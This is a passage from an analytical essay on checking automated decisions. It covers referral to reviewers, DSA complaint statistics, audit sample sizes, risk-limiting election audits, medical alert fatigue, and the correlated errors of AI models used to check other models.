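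Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the lowest accuracy that fits the evidence. In a run of 50,000 questions, their formula would rate an answer type that had passed ten out of ten reviews as only 27% accurate, and one that had passed 100 out of 100 as 88% accurate. This is safe but slow, because a type would have to pass about 13,000 reviews without an error to be rated 99.9% accurate. Those reviews would take the five reviewers in the running example more than 260 hours. The method also assumes that each type's accuracy never changes.

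Reviewers who learn that the system refers only difficult cases may become too ready to overturn its decisions. In the running example, the system decides 47 of the 50 referred cases correctly. If reviewers wrongly overturn one in 20 of those 47, they create about 2.4 errors an hour, more than the 2.1 they remove. The organisation could test for this by adding some correctly decided routine cases to the reviewers' queue.

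Difficult cases also take longer, as the reading times in the German screening study suggest. If referred cases in the running example take nine minutes instead of six, the team can review only 33 an hour, and the 17 lowest-ranked cases go unreviewed.

Estimates of r, the reviewer's chance of being wrong, usually come from past work at a normal pace. CoDoC relied on doctors' earlier readings, and Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. But patent examiners granted more applications when they had less time, and a steady stream of hard cases may similarly make reviewers less accurate. A referral that would cut the chance of error from 20% to 10% achieves nothing if pressure raises the reviewer's error rate to 20%. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) cites early work on this problem, called "fatigue-aware" learning to defer. Before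 using a referral system, an organisation should measure its reviewers' accuracy on referred cases at the workload it plans to give them.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

People affected by a decision often have information that the system lacks, and their complaints can reveal errors it made with confidence. Online platforms provide the most detailed public figures on reviews prompted by complaints. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to tell users why their post was removed or their account suspended, and to let them contest the decision. Platforms must also publish how many complaints they receive and how they resolve them.

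The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 3.8 billion decisions from 367 platforms over a recent 180-day period, 43% of them fully automated. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. For most of these uploads, a person reviews the decision only if someone complains.

Users contested 165 million decisions in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they published an outcome, as Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates from their reports. At six minutes each, those complaints would have kept about 4,500 people busy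 full time for the six months. Reversal rates varied widely:

| Service | Complaints, July to December 2025 | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The share of decisions that users contest is harder to establish, because platforms count decisions inconsistently. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the public database with the platforms' own reports for the same six months. TikTok's report lists 258.7 million decisions taken on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database lists 169.2 million. The 15.4 million complaints are about 6% of the first figure and 9% of the second. Both percentages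 are approximate, since some complaints concern earlier decisions. The Commission and the platforms discussed such inconsistencies on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Even if people contested only 6% of decisions, the system in the running example would receive 300 complaints an hour. That is six times what its reviewers can handle, so the organisation would have to rank complaints as well.

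### Why reversals don't reveal the error rate

TikTok's reversal rate of 46.2% does not mean 46.2% of its decisions were wrong. People who believe a platform made a mistake are more likely to complain than people who know they broke the rules, so contested decisions contain a much larger share of errors than other decisions do.

By the larger count, TikTok reversed about 2.8% of its decisions, which is the contested share multiplied by the reversal rate. If every reversal corrected an error, the error rate would be 2.8% if every wronged user complained, about 8% if only a third did, and about 28% if only a tenth did. The published complaint figures would be the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from them which is true.

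Even 2.8% is not a firm minimum, because a platform may reverse a decision that was correct at the time, for example after a seller supplies a missing document. Trujillo and colleagues report that TikTok puts the precision of its automated moderation at 97.6%, so 2.4% of the content it flags breaks no rule. That is slightly less than the share of decisions it reversed after complaints. If both figures described the same errors, almost every wronged user would have had to complain and win, which is hard to believe. More likely, the two figures measure different things or TikTok's precision estimate is too high.

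The number of people who complain also depends on how easy it is to complain. GFF, a German civil rights group, argues in a complaint about TikTok that users often cannot tell why the platform acted against them and so cannot contest the decision effectively. It also objects to long delays. According to Maynard, YouTube suspended users 1.5 million times in the half-year for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded. These suspensions may discourage other users from complaining.

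Users who lose a complaint can take it to an independent body. In *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026) writes that most people did not know these bodies existed when they opened in 2024. Hughes runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, which received 23 cases on its first day and 128 on a day in May 2026. To discourage weak cases, the Commission had first proposed charging users a fee that they would get back if they won. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) write that the service is free in practice because bodies that charge lose users to those that don't. The three writers work with a group of online platforms, which pay for these disputes, and argue that free access increases the number of cases but lowers quality.

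Maynard reports that these bodies decided 85.5% of their cases against the platforms in the second half of 2025, but many of those cases were never examined on their merits. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that 72% of its decisions over a year went to the user automatically because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. Where the centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Even that rate covers only people determined enough to complain to an outside body, so it doesn't apply to moderation as a whole.

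### Errors that nobody reports

Complaints are still useful for finding errors, even though they can't show how common errors are. Suppose the reviewers in the running example use ten of their 50 hourly reviews for complaints instead of the ten lowest-ranked referrals. If each of those referrals had a 2% chance of being wrong, the reviewers miss an average of 0.2 errors an hour. If only one complaint in ten is justified, they find an average of one error an hour, and it may be one the system was confident about.

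That exchange works only if the person harmed learns of the error soon enough. People usually notice when their post disappears. But if the AI wrongly labels a woman's mammogram normal, she receives a reassuring letter and has no reason to question it. She may not learn of the cancer until she feels a lump or goes to her next screening, and by then even a successful complaint cannot give her the earlier treatment she missed.

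A screening programme that received no complaints about low-risk scans could therefore be missing many cancers or none. Referring the scans the AI is uncertain about does not help with a tumour it confidently overlooked, and referring the scans with the highest stakes does not narrow the choice much, because a missed cancer would be serious for every woman screened. The programme can find such errors before symptoms appear only if someone also examines unreferred scans, for instance in a random audit.

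## How much can a sample of reviewed cases reveal?

An audit sample is a set of cases that an organisation draws at random from all of a system's decisions for people to check. Any decision can be drawn, including confident errors that nobody complains about, so the sample can show how often the system is wrong. But a small team needs a long time to check enough cases, and the system keeps making decisions in the meantime.

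### How many checks it takes to find an error

If a system gets a share p of its decisions wrong, the chance that n random cases are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, that figure has to fall to 5%, which requires

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At the running example's error rate of 0.1%, n is about 3,000. The five reviewers together check 50 cases an hour, so they need 60 hours, even if they recognise every error they see.

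The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small error rates ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n is roughly 3/p. The same approximation gives the rule of three: if n random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication.

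A small number of cases can't rule out a rare harm, even when no harm has been reported. In Utah, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received from January to September, according to company data cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Even if someone had followed up 600 patients and found no harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as one in 200. The lack of reports is even weaker evidence, because perhaps nobody followed up the patients.

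The limit of 3/n is deliberately pessimistic, not a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when several such limits are combined. If an AI process has five steps and reviewers find no errors in 3,000 checks of each, adding the five limits of 0.1% gives a total error rate of 0.5%, but all five steps are unlikely to be at their limit at once.

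Measuring an error rate takes far more checks than finding one error. If reviewers find three errors in 3,000 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.29%. To estimate the rate to within a fifth of its true value, they would need to find about 96 errors, which would take the five reviewers more than 1,900 hours.

### Errors made before anyone notices

If the error rate in the running example jumped to 1%, about 300 checks would be enough, and the reviewers would need only six hours. But the system would be making 50 wrong decisions an hour instead of five, so by the time the reviewers finished, it would have made as many wrong decisions as it would have during the longer review at the lower rate.

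| Error rate | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing an error | Time needed | Wrong decisions made by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 60 hours | 300 |
| 1% | 299 | 6 hours | 299 |
| 10% | 29 | 35 minutes | 290 |

The last column hardly changes because the error rate cancels out. If the system decides V cases an hour and reviewers check R of them, 3/p checks take 3/(p × R) hours. The system makes p × V errors an hour, so the total is

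errors made = p × V × 3 / (p × R) = 3 × V / R = 3 / coverage

With 1% coverage, that is 300 errors. (The average is 100, because reviewers often find an error sooner.) A more accurate system makes those 300 errors more slowly, but only higher coverage reduces their number. With the 50 reviewers needed for 10% coverage, the number would fall to 30.

The required sample is larger when reviewers overlook errors. If they catch 70% of the errors in the cases they review, it rises from 300 cases to about 430, and the rule of three becomes 3/(0.7 × n). An organisation can estimate the catch rate by planting test cases with known errors.

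The same arithmetic applies to another Utah pilot, in which an AI prescribes acne creams. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and for the next 400 within about a week. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% once a month. If the first 100 contain no errors, the error rate could still be 3%, and if all 500 contain none, it could still be 0.6%. In the last stage, the AI would make about 30 wrong prescriptions before the checks had a 95% chance of including one, plus any that go out before the next monthly check. That may be tolerable for creams whose most likely side effects are redness and dryness, but not for heart medicines.

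Reviewers can also report errors that aren't there. Wyoming counties hand-counted 5% of ballots in certain races after the 2026 election to check their machines. In Campbell County the hand counters found ten discrepancies, all of which were their own mistakes, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). When real errors are rare, false ones can outnumber them. In 3,000 checks that find three real errors, reviewers who wrongly reject one correct decision in 200 would also report about 15 false ones, making the system's error rate look six times as high as it is. A second reviewer could identify the false errors by rechecking only those 18 cases.

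### Holding decisions until the sample is clear

In acceptance sampling, factory inspectors hold each batch of goods while they test a random sample from it, and release the batch only if they find no more than a set number of defects. An organisation could check automated decisions the same way if the decisions can wait.

In the running example, the organisation could hold each batch of six hours of decisions, or 30,000 cases, until reviewers had checked 300 and found no errors. If the error rate had jumped to 1%, the reviewers would have a 95% chance of stopping the batch before its 300 wrong decisions took effect. But at the usual rate of 0.1%, a sample of 300 contains at least one error 26% of the time, so the organisation would also stop about a quarter of ordinary batches.

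Allowing one error in the sample reduces these false alarms. Reviewers then need 473 checks for the same 95% chance of stopping a bad batch, and they stop only about 8% of ordinary ones. The wait is nine and a half hours instead of six. The organisation also needs a plan for the batches it stops, because reviewing all 30,000 cases would take five people 600 hours. It could repair the system and run the cases again, but there is nothing to repair if the batch failed by chance.

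### How election audits confirm a result

Election officials can learn a lot from a small number of ballots by using a risk-limiting audit. The audit compares the reported winner with a random sample of paper ballots and continues until the evidence for that winner is strong enough or people have counted every ballot by hand. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops before a full count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a limit of 10%, a wrong outcome has at least a 90% chance of leading to a full count that corrects it.

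Their simplest version uses a test by the statistician Abraham Wald. The auditors keep a running score that starts at 1. If the reported winner has 60% of the vote, each ballot for that candidate multiplies the score by 1.18, and each ballot for anyone else multiplies it by 0.82. The auditors accept the result if the score rises above 9.9, and count all the ballots if it falls below 0.011. If the first fourteen ballots were all for the winner, that would be enough to accept the result, since 1.18¹⁴ is 10.15.

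On average, this takes 120 ballots for a winner with 60% of the vote, 480 for one with 55%, and 3,860 for one with 52%. The total number of ballots cast hardly affects these figures. Barack Obama won 61.1% of California's 13.7 million votes in 2008, and Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots could have confirmed his win.

Texas began its first statewide audit of this kind in November 2026, for a US Senate race that the winner led by about 1.2 million of 10 million ballots, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). By Lindeman and Stark's method, auditing a 56% to 44% result would take about 330 ballots. That arithmetic doesn't support the critics who, according to Radcliffe's *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (2026), called the audit inadequate because it examines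 only a fraction of the votes. One critic also wanted officials to check whether voters were eligible, which the audit can't do because it tests only whether the count matches the paper ballots.

The margin should therefore determine the sample size. *Checking election outcome accuracy* (2009) shows that auditing a fixed percentage of ballots checks more than necessary in one-sided races and too few in close ones. Pennsylvania uses both fixed-percentage and margin-based audits. Its counties must recount 2% of ballots or 2,000, whichever is fewer, and take part in a statewide risk-limiting audit (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026).

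Organisations that use AI can copy two of the safeguards. Officials in both states rolled ten-sided dice in public, so nobody could choose convenient ballots. Auditors also need a complete list of where the ballots are, and evidence that nobody has added, altered or lost any. Without that evidence, Lindeman and Stark write, the audit "might be mere theater". Similarly, a sample drawn from a log of automated decisions can't include any that are missing from the log.

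But a few miscounted ballots don't change an election's one outcome, while an insurer decides thousands of separate claims and each wrong refusal harms someone. A sample of 97 cases could confirm that the system in the running example is right more often than not, but that is of little use because the sample would have a 91% chance of containing none of the system's errors.

### Raising the alarm early

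In Wald's sequential test, reviewers look at the evidence after each case and stop as soon as it is clear. This suits an AI system that runs continuously, because reviewers need not wait for a monthly total. The test's limits are set to allow for these repeated looks. An ordinary test's limits are not, so checking it more often raises the chance of a false alarm.

The organisation in the running example could raise an alarm whenever reviewers find two errors within 100 cases of each other. At the usual error rate of 0.1%, this would cause a false alarm about every 230 hours. If the rate jumped to 1%, the alarm would come after about five hours on average. Raising an alarm at every error would shorten that to two hours, but would cause a false alarm every 20 hours.

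Sequential testing saves more reviews when the answer is clear. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tested AI models for bias. On one dataset and one measure of bias, its sequential audits needed about 200 queries on average. With another measure on the same dataset, they needed about 2,500 to 2,750, compared with 3,362 for a fixed sample, and were much less accurate. The paper attributes this partly to results close to the permitted limit, where a small sample can easily give the wrong answer. A sequential test may therefore detect a tenfold jump in errors quickly but miss a slow rise from 0.1% to 0.15%.

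### Checking some cases more often than others

An organisation can randomly check serious cases at a higher rate than minor ones, accepting more small errors in return for fewer serious ones. Of the 5,000 decisions an hour in the running example, 250 might be about cancer treatment and the rest about minor claims. If reviewers use 40 of their 50 checks on the cancer cases, they check 16% of them and are 95% likely to find an error by the time about 19 have been made, rather than 300. They then check only 0.2% of the minor claims, where about 1,400 errors would be made before they are as likely to find one.

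It must then reweight the results. Reviewers check one cancer case in 6.25, so each error they find there counts as 6.25 errors, while each error they find among the minor claims counts as 475. Suppose they find eight errors in cancer cases and one in a minor claim during a 40-hour week. The weighted total is 525 errors in 200,000 decisions, or 0.26%. Without the weights, the estimate would be nine errors in 2,000 checks, or 0.45%. But the weighted figure depends heavily on the one minor claim, which accounts for 475 of the 525 errors. If the reviewers had not drawn that claim, the estimate would have been 0.025%.

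The same reweighting lets reviewers combine random checks with checks of uncertain cases. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which people review every case below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. The threshold rises sharply when a spot check finds an error above it, so that people review more cases, and falls slightly each time they find an error below it. Over time, the share of errors that escape review settles near a level the organisation chooses, even if the AI's confidence scores are poor.

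The method works best where errors are common. Gibbs and colleagues ran two safety tests, in which 30% and 21% of the outputs were errors, and they caution that the guarantee may be weak when errors are rare. In the running example, if ten of the 50 hourly reviews go to spot checks, reviewers see about 0.2% of the confident decisions. By the paper's formula, the system would have to make more than 10,000 errors, which would take 2,000 hours, before the guarantee held to within five percentage points. The method also assumes that reviewers are always right and puts no limit on how many cases they receive.

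Reserving ten reviews for spot checks is still worthwhile as a warning system. Reviewers would have to skip the ten lowest-ranked referrals, which might contain 0.2 errors an hour, and the spot checks would normally find only about one error every 225 hours. But they would reveal if the system's confident decisions started to go wrong, although the system would make about 1,500 errors before reviewers had a 95% chance of seeing one.

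### An audit of eye screening in India

One of the largest published audits of an AI system in use covers eye screening in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The system, called ARDA, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and has screened more than 600,000 patients. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how auditors drew about 400 images at random each quarter from everywhere the system was in use. Three American eye specialists graded each image. The published results cover 4,537 patients at 45 sites run by the largest partner, Aravind Eye Hospitals, between January 2019 and July 2023.

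The specialists found severe disease in 146 patients. ARDA had rated four of these cases as moderate, but it refers moderate cases too, so all 146 patients were due to see a specialist. For a wider group of conditions that threaten sight, it failed to refer 3.7% of patients. About half of the patients it labelled severe did not have severe disease.

Finding no missed referrals among 146 severe cases is a good result, but by the rule of three the true miss rate could be as high as 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that ARDA has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease, so a 2% miss rate would mean about 450 others went home without a referral. The audit counted only images on which all three specialists agreed. That probably removed some of the hardest cases, on which the AI may do worse. Several of the researchers work for Google, which helped develop the system.

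The sample was large enough to assess four and a half years of screening but too small to reveal a new fault quickly, because it contained only about eight severe cases per quarter. If an update had made ARDA miss one severe case in ten, a quarter's sample would have had only a 57% chance of containing at least one miss. Auditors could see more severe cases by sampling more of the patients ARDA rated as moderate or worse, but it already refers those patients. To find missed referrals, auditors have to review patients it cleared.

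### Where random checks fail

Random checks can miss errors concentrated in a small group. The system in the running example makes five errors an hour, and all five might involve people with one rare disease, who account for ten cases an hour. The system would get half of this group's cases wrong, yet its overall error rate would be 0.1%. Reviewers would draw a case from the group about once every ten hours and might not see a pattern for weeks. If they sampled the group separately, five cases would give them a 97% chance of finding at least one error.

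*Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* describes separate sampling of this kind for human readers. A provider in England has a second radiologist re-read 5% of the scans reported as negative, chosen so that every site and every reader is represented. This works for groups that someone thought of in advance. If the errors affect people with an unusual combination of illnesses that nobody has listed, the sample will include those people only by chance.

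Sampling is also too slow to catch a sudden fault. If an update made every decision in the running example wrong, the first case checked would reveal it, but that check takes six minutes, and the system would have decided 500 cases by then. Knight Capital's faulty software made about 530,000 trades every six minutes, so only an automatic stop would have been fast enough.

In other fields, reviewers can't tell whether a decision was right. A radiologist who re-reads a mammogram can't find a tumour that is invisible on the image, so auditors still have to wait for interval cancers. Even visible tumours are scarce. If there is about one cancer per 5,000 low-risk scans, a screening programme in which radiologists don't read those scans would need to have about 15,000 of them checked for a 95% chance of finding one. If the AI then became twice as likely to miss a visible cancer, the next 15,000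 would contain six on average instead of three. The count could easily rise from three to six by chance, and an alarm set to go off falsely only about 3% of the time would miss the change more than half the time.

Finally, an audit corrects only the cases in the sample. Other people the system has wronged benefit only if the organisation acts on what it learns. If reviewers find that an insurer wrongly refused a claim because of an outdated rule, the insurer can look up everyone else it refused under that rule and pay them. But if an AI misread a faint shadow on one woman's scan, there may be no rule to search by, and reviewers would have to read other women's scans to find the same mistake.

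## Can automated checkers take over part of the review?

A random audit corrects only the errors in its sample. In the running example, software could instead check all 5,000 decisions made each hour and send only the suspicious ones to the five reviewers. Whether this works depends mainly on how often the checker flags sound decisions and how often it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks.

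### Rules, proofs and second opinions

A fixed rule checks for a property defined in advance, such as a drug dose above a safe maximum or a share order above a hard limit. It can show that a case has the property, but not that the decision is right. Rules work well when the property almost always means an error, but they raise many false alarms when it only hints at one.

Mechanical verification can establish that an answer is correct. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from earlier steps or stated assumptions. Similar tools can prove that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests cover only the inputs someone tried. A person must still check that the theorem or specification matches what people meant, but it is often much shorter than the proof or program. Naito therefore excludes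 fields that have a mechanical test of correctness from the argument that the review load will outgrow people's capacity.

Few decisions about people can be tested this way. Reid and colleagues describe software as an exception because programs can check its output and errors show up quickly, while legal work needs a qualified practitioner to assess it. Nobody can write a specification that separates every mammogram with a faint tumour from every mammogram without one, and an insurance claim may leave out facts needed to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary.

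For these decisions, an organisation can use a second AI model to read the case and judge the first model's answer. The second model can handle almost any text or image without a written rule. But its judgment may also be wrong, so it can only make errors less likely, and nobody knows by how much until someone measures it.

### How many false alarms can a team bear?

Suppose a checker catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of sound decisions. If V is the number of decisions an hour, p the error rate, d the share of errors the checker catches, and f the share of sound decisions it flags, then

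alerts an hour = V × (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

In the running example, that means 4.5 real alerts and about 100 false ones, and the team can examine 50 cases. The table keeps the catch rate at 90% and changes only the false alarm rate.

| Sound decisions flagged | Alerts an hour | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 754 | 0.6% | 76 |
| 2% | 104 | 4% | 11 |
| 0.9% | 49 | 9% | 5 |
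| 0.1% | 9 | 47% | 1 |

The five reviewers could handle a false alarm rate of about 0.9%, or 0.8% if they keep a tenth of their time free to avoid long waits. When errors are rare, the limit is always slightly below coverage, so a team that can review 1% of decisions needs a checker that wrongly flags fewer than 1% of them.

Even a checker that raises more alerts than reviewers can check is much better than none. If the reviewers picked 50 of the 104 alerts at random, they would see about 2.2 errors an hour, compared with 0.05 if they picked from all decisions. A less sensitive setting might help them more. If it cut false alarms to 0.5% and the catch rate to 70%, the team would receive about 28 alerts an hour, have time for all of them, and see 3.5 errors.

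AI checkers can raise far more false alarms than this. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI grader agreed with human graders, who had the official answers, on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. The AI caught 96.8% of the wrong answers but also rejected 15% of the right ones, for example when they left out detail. Because 28% of the answers in the test were wrong, most of its rejections were justified. In the running example, a checker with the same rates would raise about 754 alerts an hour, and fewer than one in 150 would be real. A high agreement rate in a test with many errors therefore doesn't show that a checker is usable where errors are rare.

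### Alert overload in hospitals

Hospitals have long experience with automatic alerts, most of which come from fixed rules. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the monitors on 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. Of the 2,558,760 alarms, 381,560 were audible, which was 187 per bed per day, or one about every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. Harmless movements such as brushing teeth can set off a monitor. The checker in the running example would do worse, with about 96% of its alarms false.

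Staff who hear so many alarms may stop noticing them. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in an American hospital in 2010 after several low heart rate alarms that nobody on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The problem persists with newer devices. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and staff had sometimes deliberately switched the alarms off.

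Doctors also override most warnings about prescriptions. At two Saudi hospitals, software raised 4.4 million alerts on 5.1 million prescribed medicines, and staff overrode 95% of them, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*.

Many of these overrides may be correct. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 382 alerts about 20 drugs whose warnings doctors frequently dismissed, and judged only 7.3% clinically relevant, so a doctor could have overridden nine in ten such alerts and been right every time. The harm comes from overriding the few relevant alerts. In the Saudi hospitals, assessors most often disagreed with overrides of drug allergy warnings. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends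 that, alongside the override rate, managers track how many alerts staff receive, how many call for action, and whether patients come to harm.

The number of alerts per patient seems to matter more than the total amount of work. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 New York clinicians who received reminders about care such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. At that rate, three extra reminders would cut acceptance by about two-thirds. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. Seeing more patients made no detectable difference, and acceptance of new reminders did not decline over time.

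The study compared clinicians who may have differed in other ways and who received reminders while doing other work. Reviewers whose whole job is to examine alerts might respond better. Still, the results suggest that removing repeated and irrelevant alerts may help more than reducing the number of cases.

### How well do AI models review other models' work?

AI code reviewers are improving quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. The best AI reviewer using a model available by July 2026 identified the bug in its top five comments for 71.9% of the changes. A reviewer using a model from February did so for 47.7%.

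On 800 changes to a large company's private code, the AI's performance fell by up to 25.5 percentage points, partly because finding the bugs required more knowledge of the project. Every change in the test contained a bug, so the results don't show how often the AI would wrongly flag bug-free code.

The AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change went in, and 64.2% of the bugs that they had missed and people discovered only later. The second result is strong evidence that an AI reviewer can add to human review, although the test leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

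A harder test gave much lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine review systems, most built on older models, on 174 known defects. The best found about a third. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool from Google, found only 8.1%, though 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged the tool by how useful its comments were would have greatly overestimated its ability to catch errors.

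Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are another difficult case, because no proof checker can read them directly. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a proof passed only if all three AI judgments were passes. The result differed from the human grader's on 121 of 1,000 proofs, with the AI passing 45 that the person failed and failing 76 that the person passed. The person had given 32 of the 45 a borderline mark of 4 or 5, which the AI's scoring scheme did not allow.

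Other disagreements are more worrying. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that AI judges sometimes identified a fatal error in a proof and still gave it a generous mark. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) used 48 human-marked competition solutions, many containing deliberate errors. Experts agreed with each other more closely than any tested model agreed with them.

### When two models make the same mistake

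Suppose a second model judges every case in the running example and, like the first, gets 0.1% wrong. If the two models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on one case in a million, or once every 200 hours. If the second model were instead wrong on 60% of the cases that the first gets wrong, three errors an hour would pass both. The second model's overall accuracy is the same in both situations, so the protection it adds depends on how often it is right when the first model is wrong.

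An overlap of 60% is realistic for some tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as if their errors had been independent. This implies that when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time.

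Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula to estimate how many independent judges a group is worth:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In this formula, n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors (0 if independent, 1 if identical). With a correlation of 0.56, the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

Adding models helps only up to a point, because for any positive correlation ρ the formula never exceeds 1/ρ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine older models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent.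 When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. People often disagree about these questions too, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible answers.

The problem extends across many models and more than one kind of task. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

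*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't show which models were right.

A checker with a different design may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The language models repeated 96.0% of one decision model's most confident errors and 86.5% of the other's. If the errors were independent, about half would have matched. Some of this agreement may come from doubtful human labels. But if the errors are real, a second model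 would often miss the same confident mistakes that people don't see when only uncertain cases are sent to them.

A second model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. A review by the model that wrote the material plus a review by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. The mixed pair wasn't clearly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two models. Song also could not verify the origin of some of the records.

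How differently the second model generates text may matter more than which company made it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's, a rough measure of how similarly they generate text. The least similar pairs agreed on wrong answers about half as much as the most similar pairs, after accounting for chance agreement.

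But a model that makes different errors may also make more of them. When Hossain and colleagues added weaker models to a group of leading ones, the group's errors became more independent, but its majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the best three models alone.

### Should people supervise the checker or the cases?

Testing a checker takes about the same number of hours whether it then handles 5,000 decisions or 5 million. This is the main argument for having people supervise the checker instead of reviewing individual cases. If they know what share of errors it catches, they can estimate how many get through, which they can't do from a record of approvals.

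At the extreme, AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision, which Yang and colleagues call a "lights-off" software factory. They conclude that AI reviewers still miss too many bugs for people to stop supervising them. Pereira and colleagues likewise advise using these tools to assist human reviewers, not to decide alone which code changes to accept.

Naito objects that a checker that is only probably right must itself be checked. A person who approves decisions because an unverified checker passed them is certifying work that nobody has reviewed. In the running example, that person would be trusting the checker on about 4,900 cases an hour instead of trusting the system on 5,000. A third model that checked the second would also need to be checked.

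This is a good argument against an untested checker but a weaker one against a tested checker. People can learn how often a checker fails without reviewing every verdict or using another model, by testing it on cases whose answers they already know. The test doesn't show whether the checker failed on a particular case outside the test.

The two positions therefore disagree partly about what review is for. A well-tested checker that sends people a manageable number of alerts could reduce errors far more than random review of 1% of cases. But it does little to meet the aim of having a person understand and answer for each decision, because nobody has examined the cases it passes.

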